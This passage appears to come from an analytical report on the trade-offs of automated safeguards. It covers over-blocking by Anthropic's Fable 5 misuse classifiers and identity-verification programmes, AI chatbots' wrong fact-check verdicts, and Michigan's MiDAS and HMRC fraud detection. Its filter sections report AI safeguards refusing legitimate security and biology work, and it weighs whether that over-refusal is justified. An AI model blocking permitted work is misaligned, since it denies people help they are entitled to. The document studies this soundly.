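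The overall 36% is even less informative, because it depends on how many biology questions the testers chose to include. They tested one version of the filter, and warn that Anthropic can change it at any time. The zero for computer security covers only textbook knowledge, so it doesn't contradict the complaints of people doing practical security work. The testers also found that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a blocked question produced an error message rather than an answer from Opus. The launch announcement doesn't mention this problem, which can halt a larger automated job.

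A better measurement would take a random sample of real requests and have experts judge which ones were harmless. Anthropic could do this, but its published figures give only the change in fallbacks or false positives, without a starting level. In August 2026 it announced that it had rewritten the rules used to train its biology classifier, describing harmless uses in detail, and had retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

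Everyday health questions and school biology now mostly go through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This is roughly what one would expect if training can fix a filter's errors but can't resolve whether an ambiguous request comes from a defender or an attacker.

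For computer security, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives with the next version, Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* says more cautiously that "some users" could see this reduction. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the reduction is partly because users may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from changing the rules rather than applying them more accurately. The change still helps defenders, but it means accepting that some attackers will use the model to look for vulnerabilities.

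The 85% and 60% reductions don't measure how many harmful requests the filters miss. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, and that testing of Fable 5.1 found no critical way around its security filters. These results are reassuring, but Anthropic gave no miss rate to compare with the reductions.

### The argument over blocking too much

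Anthropic defends its broad filters by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the filters. Releasing the model with broad filters let the people they didn't block use it in the meantime. Some security researchers agreed. Suiche, of the security startup Tolmo, said in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that it is better to catch too many people at first and relax the filters over time.

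Over-blocking can be justified even when the chance of disaster is small. Suppose it costs ten million users a dollar each in worse answers. If it also lowers the chance of an attack that would do 100 billion dollars of damage by one in a thousand, the expected benefit is 100 million dollars, ten times the cost. If it lowers the chance by only one in twenty thousand, the benefit is five million dollars and the filter isn't worth it. How much the filter lowers the chance depends largely on whether a blocked attacker can go elsewhere.

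Critics say that attackers can use models without these filters. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, wrote after the Hugging Face incident that there is no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that attackers don't respect any guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities. Delangue's business depends on open models, but criminals can download GLM-5.2 too, and it reportedly performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

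Sacks's argument is strong for tasks that a freely available model can already do, but weak for those that only the most capable models can do. Anthropic partly accepts this. It wants Fable 5's filters to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, and to restrict the rest less. It didn't follow this approach after the Amazon report. Its tests showed that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocked the technique, after the US government had responded to the report with export controls on Fable 5. The block interfered with harmless coding requests and probably denied attackers very little.

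Some defenders switch to other AI models when safeguards block their work. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry blog post by a software engineer, describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer switched to open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, running on servers in the EU, which confirmed the flaw and helped to fix it. This is one person's account, but Axios also quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions.

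Filters could backfire, allowing more attacks to succeed, if enough defenders lose good tools while attackers keep theirs. Suppose that without filters, attackers would launch 1,000 attacks and defenders would stop 80% of them, leaving 200 that succeed. If the filters prevent 100 of the attacks, they backfire once defenders stop fewer than about 78% of the other 900. If the filters prevent half of the attacks, defenders would have to stop fewer than 60% of the rest. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks filters prevent or how much they weaken defenders, so both sides of this dispute are largely guessing. Defenders who switch to an open model that works nearly as well lose little, which makes a backfire less likely but gives them less reason to return to the filtered model.

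### Letting defenders prove who they are

The obvious remedy is to check who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber loosen the filters for approved security professionals. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology and offers the restricted Claude Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted.

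These programmes supply information that the text of a request lacks. Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers all send the same kind of request. A filter that uses only the text must either block them all, which produces 990 false positives, or allow them all, which produces 10 misses. If a programme approves 900 of the defenders and mistakenly approves one attacker, the company can answer those 901 and block everyone else, which leaves 90 false positives and one miss. The 90 blocked defenders can't get approval or haven't applied, and they probably include many volunteers and small firms.

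Approval may take longer than an emergency allows. According to ./techtipsy, applicants to Anthropic's programme must submit an identity document, wait several business days and may still be turned down. If Hugging Face had applied on the Monday the attack ended, it might well have published its findings before getting an answer. Lee argues that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Companies can apply in advance, but many won't think to do so until they need approval.

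In July 2026, PromptArmor found that Anthropic's cyber programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5. Security teams also reported that some blocks continued on models whose filters were supposed to be looser. Wider access to Mythos had no clear timeline at launch, an Anthropic executive told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

Privacy is another obstacle. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. The logs of a break-in may contain passwords and customers' details, which many companies can't let leave their own systems, even if the filters would allow the request. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system, due later in 2026, that keeps the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. This would remove much of the privacy objection for large customers. DeGrazia, who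 teaches a course on using local models in investigations, recommends local models for this work but doesn't think they should replace commercial ones.

Companies also find it hard to check identities at scale. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including defenders. Fable 5 didn't return until July 1.

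### Holding the model back

In June, Anthropic had preferred a broad filter to a late release, but in November it made the opposite choice for its next models. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The pause applies only to new models, so people can still use Anthropic's current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

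Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks to give its researchers time to develop new protections. Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Pausing general release avoids false positives on the new model, because the public has no access to it. The pause also keeps the model from attackers, but ordinary defenders have to use older models. How much this hurts defenders depends on how long the pause lasts and what attackers can get from other companies in the meantime. Better classifiers could shorten the pause by making fewer mistakes, but Anthropic will still need to know more about who is making truly dual-use requests.

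OpenAI has made similar compromises. According to Axios, it gives unrestricted access to its models' security abilities only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. The US government also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances that the model's security guardrails were robust. Z.ai instead published the weights of GLM-5.2, so it cannot control who uses the model or block a request. The model was therefore available to Hugging Face's defenders when they needed it, and it is equally available to attackers.

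## AI fact checks that leave readers worse informed

An AI fact checker gives readers a verdict on a claim but doesn't remove it, so its value depends on what they believe afterwards. False reassurance occurs when a fact check changes people's belief in a claim that it judged wrongly or didn't judge at all. For example, a reader might trust a fake story because the site put a warning on a different one. Another might ask a chatbot about a fake video and be told that it is real. A wrong verdict can also make people doubt something true.

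Researchers often measure the effect of fact checks on discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points, while someone who believes everything, or nothing, scores zero. A fact checker backfires if it lowers discernment. Researchers can test this directly by showing the same headlines to one group with fact checks and to another without. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on Meta's filters or Baltimore County's gun detector.

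### Labels on some headlines but not others

Experimental evidence supports the suspicion that acting against some falsehoods lends credibility to the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unlabelled ones slightly more. The warnings were based on human fact-checkers' verdicts.

Readers can reasonably infer that a headline without a warning label is more likely to be true. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine 40 headlines and label the 20 that are false. Of the 80 unlabelled headlines, 30 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is false is 37.5% instead of 50%. A reader who trusts unlabelled headlines slightly more is right on average, but is also slightly more likely to believe each of the 30 false headlines that nobody checked.

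In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some people saw no labels, and the rest saw six of the 12 false headlines labelled as disputed by fact-checkers, in wording Facebook had used. The warnings lowered the ratings of labelled headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised those of unlabelled headlines by 0.011. Both effects were tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the labels.

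In the second experiment, which used a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped false headlines | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Unstamped false headlines | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

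In this experiment, the "FALSE" stamps lowered the average for false headlines from 29.8% to about 21%, with the three-quarters that were stamped at 16.1% and the rest at 36.2%. But if a platform stamps only a share *t* of false headlines, the average changes by −13.7*t* + 6.4(1 − *t*) percentage points, so it rises whenever *t* is below about 32%. Pennycook and colleagues also put the break-even point at about one-third.

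Platforms label much less than that. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts on X whose truth users had questioned in early 2026. Only 3.3% displayed a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. But the break-even calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size however few labels there are, which is doubtful. If fact-checkers examined only 3% of the 100 headlines, an unlabelled one would still be about 49% likely to be false, so a sensible reader would hardly change their mind. Labels could backfire at such low rates, but these experiments don't show that they do.

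Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, because people could then tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. X's rules prevent this remedy. Volunteers can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X doesn't display it under the post. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes on the posts they studied.

### ChatGPT's verdicts in 2023

An AI system could in principle check and label every headline. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to such checks. They recruited 2,159 people who matched the US population on age, race, education and party, among other things, and showed them 40 real political headlines. Half were true, and both the true and the false headlines were split evenly by which party they favoured. One group reported which headlines they believed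 and another which they would share. Within each group, some people saw no fact checks, some saw ChatGPT's verdict under every headline, some could click a button to reveal that verdict, and some saw fact checks written by a person.

The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web. It judged the false headlines well but the true ones poorly.

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
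|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people who saw all of its verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw no fact checks. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Human-written fact checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines.

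DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in the four true headlines ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by about 9. The second result is weak evidence because it rests on only two headlines. Belief in the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false did not change significantly, so its correct verdicts did little to offset the harm from its mistakes.

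The experiment can't show whether people would trust a person more than an AI that gave the same answer, because the human and AI conditions differed in other ways. The researchers recruited the group that saw human fact checks a year after the others. Those fact checks were all correct, and each began with a plain verdict and described the publisher's reputation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that ChatGPT was right about only 21 of the 40 headlines, or 52%, if "unsure" counts as wrong. The experiment does show that clear and accurate checks work better than vague and unreliable ones.

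ChatGPT's errors would matter more outside the experiment, where false headlines are rarer. In the experiment, 18 of its 22 "false" verdicts were correct. If only 5% of the headlines in someone's feed were false, about four in five of ChatGPT's "false" verdicts would be wrong at the same error rates.

### Newer models with web search

ChatGPT 3.5 is long outdated, and newer models do much better. The study closest to a replication is *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), in which 705 Americans used a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with live web search. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers made left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the chatbot by restricting the news sites each could search and telling it which outlook to adopt.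 Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

The two versions correctly labelled 80 to 91% of the true headlines and 85 to 91% of the false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly labelled 15% of the true headlines. The table shows the average change in trust, with results from the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
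|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. Excluding "unverifiable" verdicts, a checker with the effects in the first experiment would have to be right about 51% of the time to raise average trust in true headlines, and about 37% of the time to lower it in false ones. The chatbots' accuracy was well above both thresholds, but they still misled some people. Political slant made surprisingly little difference to how far people followed a verdict.

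This experiment probably overstates how well a chatbot would do with new claims. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the researchers told the chatbot to cite such sites where possible, so it could often look up the answer. The experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, and some people may have changed their ratings because they guessed that the researchers expected them to.

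Conversations with AI can also weaken beliefs that people hold more firmly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot answer their reasons with evidence. This reduced belief by 22%, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). The reduction lasted, but there was none when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence. This is probably the best evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. But in a preliminary 2026 study cited by He and colleagues, language models were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it.

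### What happens to unaided skill

Rani and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested how well people recognise fake news without a chatbot after using one for help. People may not need this skill if they always have an accurate chatbot available. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions. In each session they judged four headline-image pairs as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Then they judged new pairs on their own.

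The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items it discussed. But on the new items at the end of each session, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than at the start of the study. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

The study doesn't show that the chatbot damaged anyone's skill. No group did the same tasks without AI, so people may have got worse because they were tired or bored by the end of their third session. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, is a better test of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people learned little or nothing from a month of corrections, even though 18 of the 67 became more confident that the AI was teaching them.

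The 21-point gain also overstates how much the chatbot would help in ordinary use. Before the study, the researchers removed the six items out of 55 that their system had misclassified, so participants used a chatbot that was much more reliable than it would normally be. People who had stopped examining claims themselves would be less likely to catch the errors of a less reliable one.

How a chatbot helps may matter. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better afterwards on their own. Rani and colleagues tested many such patterns on a small sample, so this one is worth testing in a better experiment but is too uncertain to rely on.

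### Before reliable reports exist

An AI model can't judge an event it has never encountered, which DeVerna and colleagues call the "breaking news problem". Web search now solves much of this problem once somebody has published a reliable report. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories in February 2026, usually within a day of publication. The best four scored above 90%. In a test with web search switched off, scores fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

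These scores depend on well-formed questions. When the researchers added a subtle false premise to the questions, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70%, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. People who ask about a rumour often have some detail wrong, so their questions may be more like these than the original ones. Every question was also based on a BBC report, whereas in the first hours after an attack a chatbot may find nothing except the rumour itself.

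When Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, many X users asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, what was real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, identified about 130,000 Grok posts on the conflict in four days. Nearly half of them concerned misinformation or verification.

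The audit measured an error rate for only one item, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that drew more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and 34% treated it as real if replies naming other airports are included. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times when calling the video inauthentic, though a few replies were still wrong.

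Grok's replies probably reduced belief in the video overall, even though a third of them were wrong. In He and colleagues' first experiment, wrong verdicts raised trust in false headlines by 0.45 points, correct ones lowered it by 0.78, and "unverifiable" ones lowered it by 0.49. If Grok's users reacted the same way, its replies would have lowered average trust in the video by about 0.37 points. Simply telling everyone that the video was unconfirmed might therefore have worked better. This estimate is crude, because people may react differently to a video in wartime than to a headline in a survey.

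Chatbots made similar mistakes in 2026. In February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about each claim just before publishing its own article on it. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, some about the US-Israel war with Iran. Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video-game clip of a fighter jet being shot down for real footage. According to Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, Grok was inconsistent about an AI-generated video of people pledging allegiance to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, sometimes calling the video fabricated and sometimes treating it as real.

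Full Fact didn't publish the total number of questions, so the 39 errors it found don't give an error rate. Google objected that the charity had tested outdated models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the charity's articles were already online. The retest is good evidence that Gemini can use a published fact check, but it doesn't show what users would have learned an hour after the rumour began.

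Tests that do give a rate suggest that current chatbots handle most false claims correctly. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left a false story wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of a search engine's results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but it tested only ten claims.

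These rates come from claims that testers picked because they were false and spreading, so they don't apply to everything people ask. Experts find some claims hard too. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 58% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59%).

### When a check helps

The clearest difference between ChatGPT in 2023 and the chatbots of 2026 is accuracy. When a checker can't yet give an accurate answer, an explicit "cannot tell yet" is usually better than a guess. In one case during the 2025 war, a post with more than four million views claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. Grok consistently answered, in over 170 replies, that it couldn't verify the claim.

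The wording of uncertainty seems to matter. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, people believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure, and its unsure answers often contained phrases like "It is possible that". In two experiments by He and colleagues, the chatbot had to open with the label "Unverifiable", which lowered trust in false headlines in both, though not always significantly. Readers are probably less likely to take a plain label as mild support than the word "possible". Where an answer mentions uncertainty matters too. When asked about a Russian story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

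Even a well-worded "cannot tell yet" can make people doubt things that are true. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, it lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, though in the second it raised trust slightly. Such doubt could do serious harm if someone asks a chatbot whether an evacuation order is genuine. A better answer would name the sheriff's office or another authority that could confirm the order.

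Naming sources lets readers check an answer, but only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied gave a link or named a source. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The source also has to be about the claim being checked. When users asked Grok about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it concluded that the footage appeared to be real. It cited CNN and CBS News coverage of the war that was accurate but didn't establish that the video was real. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of chatbots' errors to finding the wrong source or none at all, so better search may help more than better reasoning.

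In 2023, giving readers a button to see ChatGPT's verdict on each headline didn't help. They pressed it for slightly more than half of the headlines, and their discernment was almost the same as that of readers with no fact checks. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who looked at the verdict were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. The verdict may not have caused this, since people may have looked up headlines they already found convincing and then ignored the answer.

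X users often ask Grok about posts they doubt, and many of those posts are accurate. When Grok gave a definite verdict, it judged the post true 51% of the time. Correctly confirming an accurate post can therefore help these users as much as correctly flagging a false one, and Community Notes can't confirm posts. But a check that people must request misses those who have no doubts. The fake airport video drew about one question to Grok for every 19,000 views.

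## Fraud detection that penalises before anyone checks

A family can't ignore a wrong fraud flag that stops its income, the way a reader can ignore a wrong fact check. How much harm the flag does depends largely on what has to happen before the family loses money. The process might require a notice that explains the suspicion, a month to reply, and a decision by an investigator who can see other records. If it requires none of these steps, the flag itself stops the payments before anyone asks questions.

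Suppose a benefits agency's fraud detector flags 1,000 people who each receive 300 dollars a week. Of these, 400 are ineligible and 600 are entitled to the money, and checking them all takes five weeks. If the agency keeps paying during the check, the 600 lose nothing, but 600,000 dollars goes to ineligible people, which the agency may never recover. If it stops all the payments immediately, it saves that money but withholds 900,000 dollars from people who are entitled to it. The detector is equally accurate in both cases. The agency will eventually repay the 900,000 dollars, but it probably won't cover the late fees of people who couldn't pay their rent on time.

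Whether an agency stops payments before or after checking a claim also determines who loses money when checks run late. If it keeps paying during the check, each week of backlog costs it money, so it has a reason to hurry. If it stops payments first, claimants go without the money while they wait.

### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could take a case from the first suspicion to a fraud finding, a fine and the seizure of a tax refund without anyone reviewing it. The system was rule-based rather than a learned model. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, Judge Lawson's ruling in a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, explains that it ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency supplied.

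A case usually started with a mismatch between what a claimant had reported and what an employer had paid. Some mismatches were false, because employers often reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned 6,500 dollars in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income, would be recorded as earning 500 dollars a week for the whole quarter. The person would then appear to have hidden that amount in every week of unemployment that quarter.

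Missing records caused other mismatches. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes evidence that records were lost in the move from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe, and that MiDAS couldn't read forms that staff had scanned. One claimant, Gregory Saltzman, was ineligible because he hadn't registered for work. The agency paid him for months anyway because its system had missed this, then accused him of fraud and demanded the money back with penalties. A judge threw out the accusation.

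When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the claimants alleged that some questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer used, because MiDAS was reviewing claims up to six years old. The form didn't warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, although the consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to make this clear.

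MiDAS's programming could not assess intent. It recorded intentional fraud if the claimant didn't reply in time or chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also wrote that the mistake was unintentional.

MiDAS then issued a demand for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and an examiner opened a fraud case against her the following May. She didn't answer the questionnaire and later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. In May 2015 she was told to repay 7,095 dollars and pay a penalty of 28,380 dollars. When people neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and if that wasn't enough, the agency took money from their wages.

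The 2023 appeals ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, available on FindLaw, found that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost money only months or years after the fraud findings, and that several levels of appeal were open to them before that. The court granted immunity to the two agency supervisors they were suing. But a delay doesn't protect someone who hasn't heard of the accusation. Unless the accused person objected, a case could proceed to seizure without anyone checking whether the finding was right. The gap between flag and penalty is therefore better measured by how many checks could stop the penalty than by how many days pass.

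### What the 93% error rate covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93% of the time. According to Bridge Michigan, this came from a review of 22,427 out of 53,633 computer-made fraud findings, in which the agency confirmed only 1,462 as fraud. A later and larger review is a better guide. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the accused hadn't appealed:

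| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have correctly identified many overpayments but mislabelled them as fraud, which could turn a debt of $1,000 into one of $5,000. Reviewers probably also cleared some people who had cheated. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter. The agency dropped such findings unless the employer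 supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

Cases with an investigator were reversed less often, which suggests that human involvement helped, though investigators may have received different kinds of cases. A 44% error rate is still very high. One likely reason is that staff applied the same logic trees as the computer. An investigator who follows a rule that treats an unanswered questionnaire as fraud will repeat the computer's mistake.

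The state also had a financial reason not to look closely, because it gained from a wrong finding unless somebody overturned it. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Some of the penalties were deserved, and these figures don't prove that anyone kept MiDAS running for the money.

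The agency had warnings. CSG wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud, but it also recommended that an examiner review each decision the computer proposed. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded" (Lawson, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*). By April 2014, administrative judges were blaming MiDAS for false accusations. The director turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

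By then some people had lost homes or gone bankrupt, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. MiDAS caused collateral harm on a large scale. There is no sign that it increased fraud, so it didn't backfire. But it compares badly with the best available alternative, since the agency's own consultant had proposed a version that included an examiner.

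### The opposite failure in the pandemic

Five years later the same agency let through billions of dollars in doubtful claims. At the peak in 2020, people filed 77 times as many claims as in an average week before the pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), its reply to one of the state audits, reports that the agency moved its entire Investigations Division to other work on March 28. Then, from April 5 to May 19, a programming error let people file a claim and receive a first payment on the same day, before a screening program called Fraud Manager had processed the claim. The agency cites outside estimates that $2.7 to $2.8 billion went to likely imposters on claims filed between March and October, more than 99% of it in the first 90 days of the pandemic.

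The failure wasn't entirely accidental. WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) reports that in April 2020 the agency's leaders gave the governor's office a presentation on the trade-off between paying quickly and avoiding overpayment. According to Bridge Michigan, a later audit found that the agency had removed fraud controls to process claims faster.

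Estimates of the losses differ widely because they count different things. They come from Bridge Michigan, WGVU News (2021) and two 2023 reports by the public radio network Michigan Public, *Report finds UIA ineffective in processing unemployment claims during pandemic* and *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*.

| Dollars | What the figure counts | Who produced it |
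|---|---|---|
| 3.9 billion | Payments under eligibility criteria that the agency had got wrong | State auditor, 2021 |
| 8.5 billion | Likely fraud: 2.8 billion by imposters and 5.7 billion by real claimants who probably lied | Deloitte, 2021 |
| 10.2 billion | Payments to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible | State auditor, January 2023 |
| 6.6 billion | Overpayments | State auditor, January 2023 |
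| 245 million | Payments on claims by people who were dead, in prison or otherwise barred | State auditor, December 2023 |

These sums overlap, so adding them would count some payments twice. The agency's director acknowledged "some overlap" between the first two. The 10.2 billion probably includes much of the 3.9 billion, because McClallen reports that it too resulted mostly from invalid eligibility criteria and missing certifications. Deloitte's 8.5 billion is the best estimate of fraud, and is about a quarter of the 34.5 billion dollars the state paid out up to September 2021. The 3.9 billion went to about 347,000 people and is not a measure of fraud. Bridge Michigan quotes the auditor's conclusion that the improper payments "were UIA's fault and not that of the claimants".

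In its defence, the agency says that leaders of both parties had urged it to pay quickly, that federal guidance was confusing, and that its computer system was outdated. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also accuses the auditor of "rehashing" problems it had already dealt with. Deloitte's estimates partly support this claim. They put imposters' share of payments at 9.7% between March and October 2020, and at 0.46% in the following fiscal year. But by late 2023 the agency had recovered only about 90 million dollars, around 3% of what imposters took.

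The agency also left many claims unpaid while it investigated them. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, reports that about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open in December 2022, and that the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of those cases. Many of the unpaid claims were surely fraudulent, but any honest claimants had waited without money. In April 2020, by contrast, imposters could be paid on the day they applied.

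### Families who had supposedly emigrated

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually stop being eligible, but many don't tell HMRC. To find them, the Home Office compared Child Benefit records with airline passenger data and used a fixed rule to pick out claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, explains that the passenger data included people who had planned to fly but never did. The data also left out ferries and trains, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who missed a flight because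 their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

HMRC knew that the travel data weren't enough. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence of a current British job in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, which removed 13% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants. It found 61% of them ineligible, but the other 1,411 were eligible families. HMRC considered this a strong result, and it was strong compared with its other checks.

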